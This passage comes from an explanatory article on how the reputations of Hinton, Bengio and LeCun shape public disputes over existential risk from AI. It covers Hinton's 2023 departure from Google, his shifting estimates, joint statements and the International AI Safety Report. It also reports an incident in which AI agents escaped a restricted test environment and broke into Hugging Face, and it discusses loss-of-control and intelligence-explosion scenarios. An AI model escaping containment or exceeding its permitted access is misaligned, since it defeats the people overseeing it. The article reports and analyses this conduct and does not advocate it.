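# Celebrity scientists' authority in public disputes over AI risk

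## Three award-winning scientists and the question that divides them

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun are computer scientists whose research on neural networks underlies most of today's artificial intelligence (AI), including speech recognition, machine translation and chatbots. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and the press calls them the "godfathers of AI". They now disagree in public about whether AI could wipe out humanity or permanently take control from it. Hinton and Bengio consider the danger serious and want governments to act on it, while LeCun considers it overblown.

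Few people can judge the technical arguments about AI risk for themselves, so reporters, voters and lawmakers often rely on the speaker's reputation. In this dispute, well-known scientists take opposing sides.

### The work and the prize

A neural network is a program built from layers of simple units. Each unit passes numbers to units in the next layer, and every connection has a weight that sets how strongly one unit affects another. To train the network to recognise a cat, a learning algorithm runs it on many labelled pictures and adjusts the weights until its answers match the labels. Nobody writes the rules for recognising a cat. "Deep" learning means the network has many layers.

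Neural networks were in disrepute when Hinton began graduate work at Edinburgh in 1972. Three years earlier, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had published a book on an early version, and most of the field concluded from it that neural networks were nonsense. "People thought I was just completely crazy to be working on neural nets," Hinton recalled in *Neural Net Worth*, a June 2019 profile of the three men in Communications of the ACM.

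Hinton is best known for his work on backpropagation, an algorithm that measures the error at a network's output, works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. In 1986 he, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams demonstrated that a network trained this way could discover useful internal representations of its data, though others had proposed the algorithm earlier and LeCun had developed an early version of his own. In 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a deep network in the ImageNet competition for recognising objects in photographs. It almost halved the error rate, and the rest of the field then switched to deep networks.

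LeCun worked under Hinton as a postdoctoral researcher before moving to Bell Labs. He developed convolutional networks, which apply the same small feature detector at every position in an image, so the network does not have to relearn what an edge looks like for each part of the image. He trained the first such system on handwritten digits. Bengio joined him at Bell Labs in the early 1990s and later turned to language. In a 2000 paper, he represented each word as a long list of numbers that captures something of its meaning. His group afterwards introduced a form of attention, a mechanism that lets a translation system give more weight to the relevant words of a sentence. Today's large language models, the systems behind chatbots, use both ideas.

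The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) gives the Turing Award, which is named after the British mathematician Alan Turing and carries a $1 million prize funded by Google. ACM (2019) announced the three winners on 27 March, crediting them with "conceptual and engineering breakthroughs" that made deep neural networks a critical part of computing. Hinton was then a vice-president at Google, and LeCun was chief AI scientist at Facebook. ACM gave them the award for their technical work, not for skill at forecasting how such systems will affect society.

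ACM's announcement of the award called the three scientists "Fathers of the Deep Learning Revolution", and ZME Science (2019) called them "godfathers" in its report. Universities Canada's *Geoffrey E. Hinton* calls him the "godfather of deep learning", but newspapers now write "godfather of AI", which implies that the three founded a field that was already well established when Hinton entered it. Hinton's standing rose again in 2024, when he and John Hopfield won the Nobel Prize in Physics for discoveries that enable machine learning with neural networks (University of Toronto, *Geoffrey Hinton*).

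Their careers have diverged. Hinton worked half-time for Google from 2013 until 2023, when he left to speak freely about AI's dangers. LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook (now Meta) from 2013, has since founded the company AMI Labs. He thinks the industry's focus on large language models leads to a "dead end", as NYU (2026) noted in January. Bengio stayed at the University of Montreal and in 2025 founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build trustworthy AI. It has CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). Bengio and LeCun therefore both lead organisations that will look like better investments if their founder is right about AI.

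### What exactly is in dispute

The three scientists disagree about whether there is a substantial chance that AI will cause human extinction or permanently take control away from humanity. Researchers call this possibility existential risk from AI. Most versions of it involve superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. Bengio's term, "rogue AI", is somewhat wider. The pseudonymous writer jai quotes his 2023 definition of it as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans. That would include a machine that killed a tenth of the world's population without causing extinction.

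Hinton estimates a 10% to 20% chance that AI will cause human extinction within the next few decades, so he thinks humanity is much more likely to survive than not. LeCun also expects humanity to survive, but the two disagree about how substantial the risk is and what it would justify. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that Hinton's figure is "not grounded on science" and that all of his predictions have been wrong. Hinton answered in October that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and said that a passenger would not board a bus after hearing that it had a 10% chance of crashing. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) recounts the exchange.

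The main question also includes several smaller ones. Someone who doubts the danger may think that superintelligence is a long way off, that it would have no reason to harm people, or that people could switch it off in time. Evidence against one of these beliefs does not necessarily weaken the others.

Other disputes about AI run alongside this one and often get mixed up with it:

- **Jobs.** In May 2026 LeCun called company chiefs' warnings of mass unemployment "extremely destructive", as Angelo (2026), in *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*, reported. That is a disagreement about labour markets. Unemployment on any scale would leave humanity alive and in charge.
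- **Bias and surveillance.** In the 2019 profile in Communications of the ACM, LeCun worried that companies would ignore bias in automated decisions and that governments would use AI to track people. Such systems can do this harm while working exactly as their owners intend.
- **Misinformation.** People can use present-day AI to produce false or manipulative material at scale. It becomes part of the existential question only if an AI does the manipulating in order to escape human control.

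A person can hold any combination of these positions. Hinton fears both human extinction and a society torn apart by inequality and unemployment. LeCun rejects the extinction warnings and the predictions of a jobs collapse. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, holds that AI is already doing harm, but in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) he dismisses talk of human extinction by 2030 as fantasy.

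LeCun does see a grave danger that a few owners will capture AI and so control what everybody reads and hears. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) quotes him calling this the biggest danger of all. This is a borderline case, because humanity as a whole would lose power in that event too. But it would lose that power to other people, and the existential question is about losing it to machines.

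### Where each man stands in 2026

Hinton is alarmed but not despairing. In a November interview for *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026), he was asked whether AI might really exterminate mankind and answered that there is "a significant chance of that". But he rejects the label "doomer", and his gut feeling is that "we're still in control", according to TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off’*. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reported in September that he wants independent evaluators to test AI models under government authority, and that he compares good regulation to a car's steering wheel rather than its brakes.

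Bengio uses stronger words about the present. On 16 September he told the news agency AFP that humanity is "losing control" of AI and needs guardrails like those on nuclear weapons. On 24 November CBS News published an interview with him titled *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. In October he and Hinton joined about 400 scientists in asking for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack.

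In an interview of 1 October with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, LeCun said he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. In July, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, escaped their restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hinton cites that attack as a warning, but LeCun blames "leaky and horribly designed" test environments and calls such incidents "totally preventable". He also told the magazine Le Point that AI smarter than humans is still very far off, according to Clubic's summary of the interview, *IA : non, le bain de sang dans l'emploi n'aura pas lieu*.

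Both sides have other distinguished supporters. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook, has argued for more than a decade that machines pursuing badly specified goals could escape human control. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning team, said in 2015 that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who led the creation of ImageNet, the picture collection on which Hinton's students had their success, is harder to place. She wants AI policy to rest on science, not science fiction, and puts most of her emphasis on how AI affects people now. People on both sides have also won the same honours. Li, Huang and all three Turing laureates were among the seven winners of the 2025 Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering.

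### Taking an expert's word

Suppose a patient with a damaged knee sees two surgeons. One advises an operation within the month, and the other advises exercises and a new scan in a year. The patient cannot read the scan, but both surgeons have epistemic authority for her, meaning the standing that leads others to believe something because a particular person says it. If she books the operation on the first surgeon's word, without judging his reasons, she is showing deference to him. If her brother asks why she thinks the operation is necessary and she answers that the surgeon says so, she is making an argument from authority, reasoning that a claim is true, or more probable, because an expert asserts it.

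Relying on experts can be a sensible way to judge what is probably true, and everyone does it regularly. Logic textbooks often list the argument from authority as a fallacy because an expert's claim is never guaranteed to be true. The patient's two surgeons disagree, so deferring to them gives her two answers. She can still check things she is able to judge, such as whether either surgeon specialises in knees, how their earlier patients fared, whether one of them earns more by operating, and what other surgeons advise. She can also ask each surgeon to answer the other's reasons, though once she weighs the replies she is no longer simply deferring.

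The comparison with AI fails in one respect, because surgeons have seen many knees heal or fail to heal, while nobody has yet observed a superintelligence.

People argue from authority on both sides of the AI dispute. Kennedy, writing for Channel 4 News, asked why anyone would not listen to Hinton, a man who had devoted his life to the science of AI. Capacity's *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’* (2026) similarly praised LeCun as a calm voice "grounded in four decades of actual research", but he was talking about employment, and his research was on neural networks, not labour economics. The scientists and their supporters also argue from authority. In 2023 LeCun said that people terrified of human-level AI are rarely the people who build AI models. In reply, jai listed eminent people who were worried, among them LeCun's two fellow laureates and the heads of three leading AI companies. The list refutes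 the claim that no serious expert is worried, but it gives no reason to think that the worry is correct.

Experts also defer to other experts. Hinton used to expect the gravest risks in about a decade, but he began to consider a much earlier date after learning of forecasts by Paul Christiano, who researches how to keep AI systems under human control. 24 Chasa's *Кръстникът на съвременния AI*, a Bulgarian report, relays this account from the Daily Mail, so the details should be treated with caution. If the account is accurate, readers who rely on Hinton's view of the timing are also relying partly on Christiano's forecasts.

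### Source, effect and worth

The three scientists' authority comes partly from their research and prizes, and partly from a good story. Communications of the ACM described them as "academic heretics who turned out to be right", which invites readers to think they may be right again. In a documentary quoted by iefimerida's *«Ίσως τελικά η ανθρωπότητα να ήταν καλύτερα χωρίς την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη»*, Hinton says that his reputation makes him a spokesman and that he feels a duty to risk all of it on his warning about AI.

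Another question is what effect the scientists' authority has. Senator Bernie Sanders has cited Hinton, and the concern of "some of the world's leading scientists", in calling for action on AI, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Researchers can use polls, experiments and legislative records to test whether such appeals move voters or change the text of a law. The appeals could have these effects even if the scientists are mistaken.

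It remains unclear whether a laureate's opinion is good evidence about the risk itself. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, an online essay, opens with a friend of the writer who had resisted every argument about AI's dangers until Hinton spoke out. The writer thinks the friend was right to give Hinton some weight but wrong to shift so far. It is hard to say how far the friend should have shifted, partly because the laureates trained and worked in one another's laboratories, so a count of two against one among them is a poor sample of the field. Their views can also change. In 2019 Bengio said that human-level AI "might take a very long time", and LeCun said that the smartest systems had less common sense than a house cat. Bengio has since changed sides, so anyone who deferred to him then and still does has had to change sides too.

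## Hinton's departure from Google and what it signalled

On 1 May 2023 the New York Times published an interview in which Hinton revealed that he had left Google and said that part of him regretted his life's work. Newspapers portrayed him as a scientist who gave up his job to tell the truth, a story Hinton has since called a myth.

### The first week of May 2023

The dangers he described to the Times were mostly near ones. *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023) reported that he feared "bad actors" would misuse AI and that the average person would "not be able to know what is true anymore". He also expected AI to take over more than the drudgery in people's jobs. On the larger danger, DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reported that he called the pace of progress "scary" and said he no longer believed that machines smarter than people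 were decades away. He thought companies should not scale the technology up until they understood whether they could control it. He praised Google as a "proper steward".

Hinton had told Google of his decision in March, according to Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*, and had spoken with its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, before the interview appeared. On the day of publication, he posted on Twitter that he had left so that he could talk about AI's dangers "without considering how this impacts Google". He denied leaving to criticise the company and added that "Google has acted very responsibly", according to DW. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, thanked him for a decade of contributions.

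Hinton gave more interviews within hours. Lazarus met him for The Spectator ten minutes after the Times broke the news, and Hinton told him that he had been unable to sleep for months (*The godfather of AI*, Lazarus, 2023). He also spoke to the BBC and to MIT Technology Review, which published its interview on the Tuesday (Fortune, 2023). On the Wednesday he addressed the magazine's EmTech Digital conference by video from his home, saying "I'm sounding the alarm", according to MIT Sloan. By then his emphasis had moved from fake pictures to human survival, which he said was threatened when "smart things can outsmart us". *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings* (O'Brien, 2023) also reports that he told the audience he was not sure there was a solution.

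Hinton had already spoken publicly about AI's potential for harm while still at Google, as WHDH, a Boston television station, pointed out. In March he told CBS that people needed to think hard about how to control systems that could improve themselves. In the same interview he said that Google would be much more careful than Microsoft, a remark people might discount because he was a Google vice-president. That month Bengio signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful systems, but Hinton did not.

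### Why a sacrifice makes a warning more believable

Elon Musk, Noam Chomsky and Henry Kissinger had already warned about AI, but The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs?* (2023) observed that insiders' concerns were attracting particular attention. Insiders may know more than outsiders. They may also have more to lose by speaking, which gives listeners a reason to believe they are sincere.

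Economists and biologists call this kind of act a costly signal. Suppose two employees of an AI company consider warning the public. One believes the danger is real, and easing her conscience is worth $500,000 to her. The other does not believe it, but the attention would be worth $50,000 to him. If a warning costs nothing, both will give it, and the audience cannot tell them apart. If it costs them a job worth $200,000, only the believer will give it, so her resignation shows that she is sincere. A resignation that costs $10,000 does not show sincerity, because both would still gain by resigning. In general, the cost has to be more than the insincere speaker would gain and less than the sincere speaker would.

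People vary, so how strongly a resignation suggests sincerity is a matter of degree. If 60 in 100 sincere insiders would resign to give a warning, but only 10 in 100 insincere ones would, a resignation is six times as probable from a sincere insider. This figure is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. If resigning required less sacrifice, so that 40 in 100 insincere insiders would also do it, the ratio would fall to 1.5.

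Testimony against interest works in a similar way, but here the statement itself can harm the speaker. A tobacco company's chemist who states that cigarettes cause cancer is more believable than one who denies it, whether or not she resigns. American courts normally exclude second-hand statements, but they admit some that went against the original speaker's interests when that person cannot testify, because people seldom say things that damage their own property or finances unless they believe them.

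Both arguments show only that the speaker is sincere. A man who sells his house because he expects the world to end next spring has proved that he means it, but he is probably wrong. Hinton's resignation could therefore answer the suspicion that he was exaggerating for gain, but it could not show that he was right about AI.

### What leaving cost him

By his own account, Hinton gave up rather little by leaving Google. He told the University of Edinburgh's AI history project in June 2024 that he had worked there half time and had left at the end of April 2023 "because I was old", though he used the opportunity to warn about the dangers. He was blunter in July 2025 on *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop*, an episode of the podcast One Decision. He said the media loved the story of an honest scientist who had to leave Google to tell the truth, but "it's a myth". He had left because he was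 75, kept forgetting things and could no longer program effectively. His wish to speak about the risks at a particular meeting affected only the exact date he left.

On a podcast, Hinton later called it a myth that he left Google to speak out about AI. This agrees with what he was saying at the time, though he may misremember his motives. In May 2023 he told MIT Technology Review that he had become "too old to do technical work". *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets*, published that month by DeepLearning.AI, Andrew Ng's education company, included the remark, but other reports left it out. An Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2023) reported that Hinton resigned "specifically to share his concerns", and many later profiles repeat some version of that. Even that podcast introduced him as someone who left partly to speak more freely.

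Hinton told MIT Technology Review in 2023 that he could not discuss AI safety without worrying about Google's business while Google was paying him. In 2025 he said that his boss had invited him to stay, do safety research and say what he liked. The two statements are compatible if Hinton was restraining himself, which is how he explains it. He says people who take a company's money inevitably censor themselves. He gave up a comfortable position to escape a conflict of interest, though no one had tried to silence him.

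His finances support the same conclusion. Google paid $44 million in 2013 for DNNresearch, the company he had built with two students. Even an equal third of that would be nearly $15 million before tax, so he was unlikely to depend on a half-time salary at 75. If he kept any Google shares, a warning that led to strict regulation might have lowered their value, which would make it testimony against interest, while his praise of Google's conduct would have helped to protect their value. He had also invested in Cohere, an AI company whose chief executive, Aidan Gomez, told O'Brien that talk of AI systems launching an extinction-level event was harmful to practical policy work. Any effect of Hinton's warning on that investment would have been negative.

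Hinton's losses were modest, but he gained a great deal of fame. The New Yorker's editor said on WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton: “It’s Far Too Late” to Stop Artificial Intelligence* that the magazine had put a profile of him at the centre of an issue devoted to AI. Robert Wright, who first interviewed him in 1983, when he was exuberantly championing an unfashionable method, now calls him "world-famous" and a "somber sage" in a book excerpt published by Fortune (2026). The introduction to Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* suggests that he may be better known for his campaign than for his research. He says that he had wanted to retire and has "totally screwed that up", so he may not have sought the attention, but an audience that sees only his fame cannot know that. On the podcast he also said that he quite liked being called the godfather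 of AI.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, weeks before a share sale that could value the company at $2 trillion, and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". If leaving cost him shares, he gave up far more than Hinton did. His post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, backed him publicly without resigning. Although Hubinger's post seemed to go against his own interests, many readers took it for "fear marketing", reasoning that a company advertises the power of its product by calling it deadly.

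Leaving Google made it harder to accuse Hinton of promoting its products, however little he gave up by going. It also helped his praise of the company, which he predicted would be "much more credible" once he had left. The resignation was weak as a costly signal of sincerity, but it removed one obvious reason to doubt him, although nobody who had followed his career had much cause to think him insincere.

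Hinton also revealed nothing that only an insider could know. A commentary in West Hawaii Today (2023) criticised him for claiming to blow the whistle while telling the public nothing about what went on "behind Google's doors". The complaint is fair, though limited. A whistle-blower reports hidden facts, which investigators can check. Hinton offered an expert's opinion about where a widely known technology was heading, and listeners had to judge it by his reasons or accept it on his authority.

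### The colleagues who had spoken earlier

On 2 December 2020, Google forced out Timnit Gebru, the co-leader of its ethical AI team, after a dispute over a research paper on the risks of large language models. Within two weeks, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 outsiders had signed a petition against her dismissal, according to MIT Technology Review (2020). Google fired Margaret Mitchell, another leader of the ethics work, in 2021. When Hinton's interview appeared, many people in the technology industry responded by pointing to women who had raised concerns while still employed and then lost their jobs, The Daily Dot reported.

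Mitchell told O'Brien she was upset that Hinton had not spoken out during his decade in a position of power at Google, especially after Gebru's removal. She called it "a privilege" that he could skip over discrimination, hate speech and non-consensual pornography, which were already hurting people, "to worry about something farther off".

CNN put Gebru's critique to Hinton. He replied that the concerns of Gebru and her colleagues were "rather different" from his, and that "it's easier to voice concerns if you leave the company first". He also said that their concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over.

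Speaking out is easier after leaving, as what happened to Gebru and Mitchell shows, but over 2,600 of Hinton's fellow employees had objected while still at Google. Gebru and Mitchell had accepted a risk that Hinton avoided. If accepting a risk is evidence of sincerity, their warnings deserved more credit for sincerity than his.

His claim that the concerns were different is only partly true. Fake images and text, which he stressed to the Times, are much closer to the ethics researchers' subject than extinction is. But the remark did reflect a scientific disagreement. Gebru's paper compared language models to "stochastic parrots", systems that string words together by probability without understanding them. Hinton thinks they do understand, and in the Edinburgh interview he called the parrot view "deeply wrong". He said there that he had chosen to concentrate on the existential threat because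 people already recognised the other dangers, while many dismissed this one as science fiction. This explains why he did not take up her paper as his own cause, but not silence about how Google treated her, since a scientist can think a colleague mistaken and still object to her dismissal.

Extinction would obviously be worse than a biased hiring program, but Mitchell's point was that discrimination is already happening, while extinction is conjectural. Comparing the two harms requires multiplying the severity of each by its probability, and Hinton's reply addressed only severity.

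Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who became president of the messaging organisation Signal, told Fast Company Middle East that women, especially Black women and other women of colour, had given the earliest and most concrete warnings about AI, and that people found these easy to ignore. She described the reaction to Hinton as "finally we're hearing it from the father, so it must be true." If she is right, the greater attention his warning received is not good evidence that it had more merit than theirs. Neither her criticism nor the fact that he did not defend Gebru in 2020 bears on whether his warning is true.

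### A Nobel Prize for something else

Hinton won his share of the Nobel Prize in Physics in October 2024 chiefly for the Boltzmann machine, a neural network from the 1980s whose units switch on and off at random according to a formula from statistical physics. Four months earlier, he had described Boltzmann machines to his Edinburgh interviewers as "a great idea that never worked that well". The work has no bearing on whether AI will escape human control. After the award, Hinton said he had dropped physics as a student because he could not handle the mathematics, according to Fortune (2024).

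Hinton's 2024 Nobel Prize gave him a title that reporters don't need to explain. When he left Google, they had to explain his Turing Award by comparing it to a Nobel. Prakash called it "the equivalent of a Nobel Prize in the computing world". Since 2024, they have been able to call him a Nobel laureate when reporting his fear that AI could kill everyone.

Hinton immediately used the occasion of his Nobel Prize to warn about AI. Fortune (2024) reported that he told the American broadcaster NPR that AI systems "could decide to take over" and that people needed to work out now how to prevent it. In his interview with the Nobel Prize website, published as *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, he again turned from his research to the danger, saying that the only good example he knew of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother.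 In 2026 he briefed members of Congress. When the BBC's Newsnight promoted its interview with him that September, it described him as a "Nobel Prize Winner" and the "so-called 'Godfather of AI'".

It is hard to say how much of his present audience Hinton owes to the prize, because public interest in AI was growing quickly anyway. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, attacked him in September 2026, partly over this use of scientific honours. Huang said that Hinton's extinction figure does not become scientific merely because a scientist states it. Hinton comes close to agreeing with him on that narrow point.

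### How his numbers have moved

Hinton told the Times that before 2023 he thought AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away". In March 2023 he told CBS that he had until recently expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years and now thought it might take 20 years or less. By September 2026 he was saying that the danger could arrive within ten years or even sooner, down from an intermediate estimate of 10 to 20 years. *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), gives this sequence.

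His probability estimates have changed less. In 2023 he put the chance of catastrophic consequences for humanity at about 10%, according to a later 凤凰网 article. In December 2024 he gave a 10% to 20% chance of human extinction within three decades, which Irish Examiner's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* presented as an increase. His estimate may have risen, but part of the difference could be because the two figures cover different outcomes, since a catastrophe need not cause extinction.

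In Hinton's Newsnight interview of 9 September 2026, both the 10% estimate of extinction risk and its ten-year limit came from the presenter's question. Victoria Derbyshire cited a claim then in the news because of Coxon and Hubinger, that the odds of AI wiping out humanity, perhaps in the next ten years, were above 10%. Hinton answered that nobody knew how to estimate the odds but that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". When she repeated the figure, he said "Yes", and she replied "Wow… oh my God". NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) quotes the exchange. He also said that it would be "very foolish" to put the risk as low as 1%, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*. A month later, speaking to the Guardian, he again gave an estimate of 10% to 20% over the next few decades.

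| Date | What he was estimating | Estimate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Arrival of general-purpose AI | 20 years or less | Prakash |
| 2023 | Catastrophic consequences for humanity | About 10% | 凤凰网 |
| December 2024 | Human extinction within 30 years | 10% to 20% | Irish Examiner |
| September 2026 | Human extinction, potentially within 10 years | 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" | NDTV Profit |
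| September 2026 | Time until disaster becomes possible | 10 years, perhaps less | 凤凰网 |
| October 2026 | Human extinction within the next few decades | 10% to 20% | 凤凰网 |

These estimates are only loosely consistent. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% to 20% chance over 30 years would mean only about a 3% to 7% chance over the first ten, and a 10% chance over ten years would mean about 27% over 30. The September and October answers can both be right only if most of the danger falls in the coming decade. Hinton may well think so, given how far he has shortened his timeline, but he has not presented the figures as the result of such a calculation.

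Between 2023 and 2026, Hinton roughly halved his estimate of how long it will be before the danger arrives. He also holds that nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligent system benevolent and that the research is urgent. Having less time for that research should raise the chance of failure unless something else has improved, yet his estimate of that chance has stayed between 10% and 20%. His reply to Huang suggests this is because he gives a number to convey that the risk is serious, and "10%" serves that purpose equally well in any year.

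Hinton's timelines deserve more attention than his percentage estimates of the risk, because he revised them in response to what he saw AI systems do. But the timelines are also unreliable. His prediction of when AI would replace radiologists was much too early, and he says he used to expect machines to rival human intelligence much later than he does now.

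## Bengio's advocacy and LeCun's opposition since 2023

Hinton has mostly warned about AI in his own name. Bengio also gives interviews, but since 2023 he has worked largely through jointly signed or written documents. He now chairs an international scientific report and leads a research institute. LeCun has opposed the warnings mainly as an individual, in interviews and social media posts, first while he was Meta's chief AI scientist and then as the founder of AMI Labs. Accusations that people profit from raising or dismissing fears about AI have become a large part of the dispute.

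### Bengio and the joint statements

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. Bengio signed alongside Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and over 30,000 people eventually signed. None of the leading laboratories paused, and Musk started his own AI company, xAI, the same year. LeCun said he had not signed and disagreed with the letter's premise. In April he and Andrew Ng held an online discussion about why they thought a pause was a bad idea.

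Two months after the letter, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio headed the list of signatories, which also included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

The sentence gave no reasons and was short enough for people who agreed on little else to sign it. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and one who puts it at 50% could both want reducing it to be a priority, so the number of signatures does not indicate how large the signatories think the risk is. Nor does it show what share of researchers agree, because organisers publish the names of people who sign but not of those who decline, and 350 signatures could come from asking 400 researchers or 4,000.

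In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute went much further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. Bengio and Hinton signed, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not. Other signatories included Prince Harry, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Their signatures showed that the demand had support well beyond computer science, though these three have no special knowledge of whether people could control a superintelligence. The consensus condition would also favor one side of the scientific dispute. There would be no broad consensus while Bengio and those who share his view remained unconvinced, so the ban would stay whatever LeCun thought.

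### A paper with laboratory scientists

In September 2026 Bengio and Hinton joined 20 other authors in a longer document that does give reasons. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examines what could happen as AI systems take over the research and development of new AI systems. It defines an "intelligence explosion" as an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. The co-authors include Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Eric Horvitz, the chief scientific officer of Microsoft. These three signed in a personal capacity, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom, so their companies have not endorsed the paper. LeCun took no part, as HotNews.ro noted in *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*.

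Unlike a petition, the paper includes a calculation whose steps an economist can dispute without knowing who wrote them. It estimates how fast AI would progress if AI did the research. Better AI would then amount to more and better researchers, but discoveries also become harder to make as the easy ones run out. Chan and colleagues represent the balance between these effects with a number, *r*. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1, holds steady if it is 1, and slows if it is below 1. They cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9. If *r* stayed at that level and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. They concede that the estimates rest on limited data and that a shortage of computing power for experiments might prevent the acceleration.

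Most readers will still take the paper on trust, which means trusting AI companies as well as professors. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote over 80% of Anthropic's approved code by May 2026, a figure from an Anthropic document that Clark co-wrote. Anthropic is also the source for the figure that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development in August with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. Neither figure is an independent measurement, even though Hinton's and Bengio's names are on the paper. Chan and colleagues call the companies' voluntary reporting "incomplete and uneven" and want governments to consider making it compulsory, with outside auditors to check it.

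The strictest of these duties would fall on the companies with the most advanced systems, so Pachocki and Clark were asking for rules that would bind their own employers. That looks like arguing against their own interests, though a large company can also profit from rules that hurt its competitors more. Chan and colleagues acknowledge a related danger, that badly designed powers could let a government slow down every company except a favoured one.

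The growing number of such documents has not brought an equal number of new independent judgements, because many of the same experts contributed to them. In October 2023 Bengio, Hinton and 22 other experts proposed in a paper that companies and governments spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and the journal Science published a version of it in May 2024. Ten of the 22 people who wrote the September 2026 paper had also contributed to the Science article or to the 2026 edition of the report that Bengio chairs. Three of the ten, Bengio, Hinton and the AI researcher Sören Mindermann, had contributed to both. The September 2026 paper did add twelve experts who had contributed to neither, including Andrew Barto, who won the 2024 Turing Award.

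Although the paper had many authors, the press presented it mainly as the work of famous men. HotNews.ro opened its report with the two "godfathers", and Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, attributed the warning to "AI pioneers". The first author, Alan Chan of the research institute GovAI, is not widely known.

### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio also has a different kind of authority because a government appointed him to chair the International AI Safety Report. Britain commissioned the report after hosting an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. More than 100 experts worked on the 2026 edition, and over 30 countries and international organisations back it, according to NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls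 Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit*.

A team of researchers drafts the chapters under Bengio and a lead writer. Senior advisers and a panel of experts nominated by governments and international bodies comment on the drafts, but the writers have the final say. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by contrast, government delegates approve the summaries for policymakers line by line. The AI report's writers therefore have more freedom, but a country that backs the report has not agreed to each of its findings. The writers summarise research and do not recommend policies.

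The International AI Safety Report records disagreement by describing the range of expert opinion. The January 2025 edition, for example, reports that some experts think it implausible that people will lose control of AI, some think it likely, and others see a modest risk that deserves attention because the harm would be so severe. This description is fair to all three groups but does not give their sizes, so a lawmaker could not learn from it whether LeCun speaks for half of the field or for a small minority.

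The report's treatment of open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download, run and modify, is a good test of its balance because LeCun cares about them so much. According to NDTV's summary, the 2026 edition found that such models encourage research, innovation and competition, which is LeCun's own case for them. It also found that users can remove their safeguards more easily and that a developer cannot recall a model after releasing it.

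Bengio has signed a call to ban superintelligence, so it is reasonable to ask whether he should chair a neutral survey of the evidence. The contributors include Hinton and Russell, but also Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists who have argued that AI is a "normal technology" and that talk of superintelligence misleads people. LeCun is not a contributor. Including sceptics makes it less likely that an overstated finding will go unchallenged, but it is a weaker safeguard against bias in which subjects get a chapter and how much space each receives.

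### LawZero and its funders

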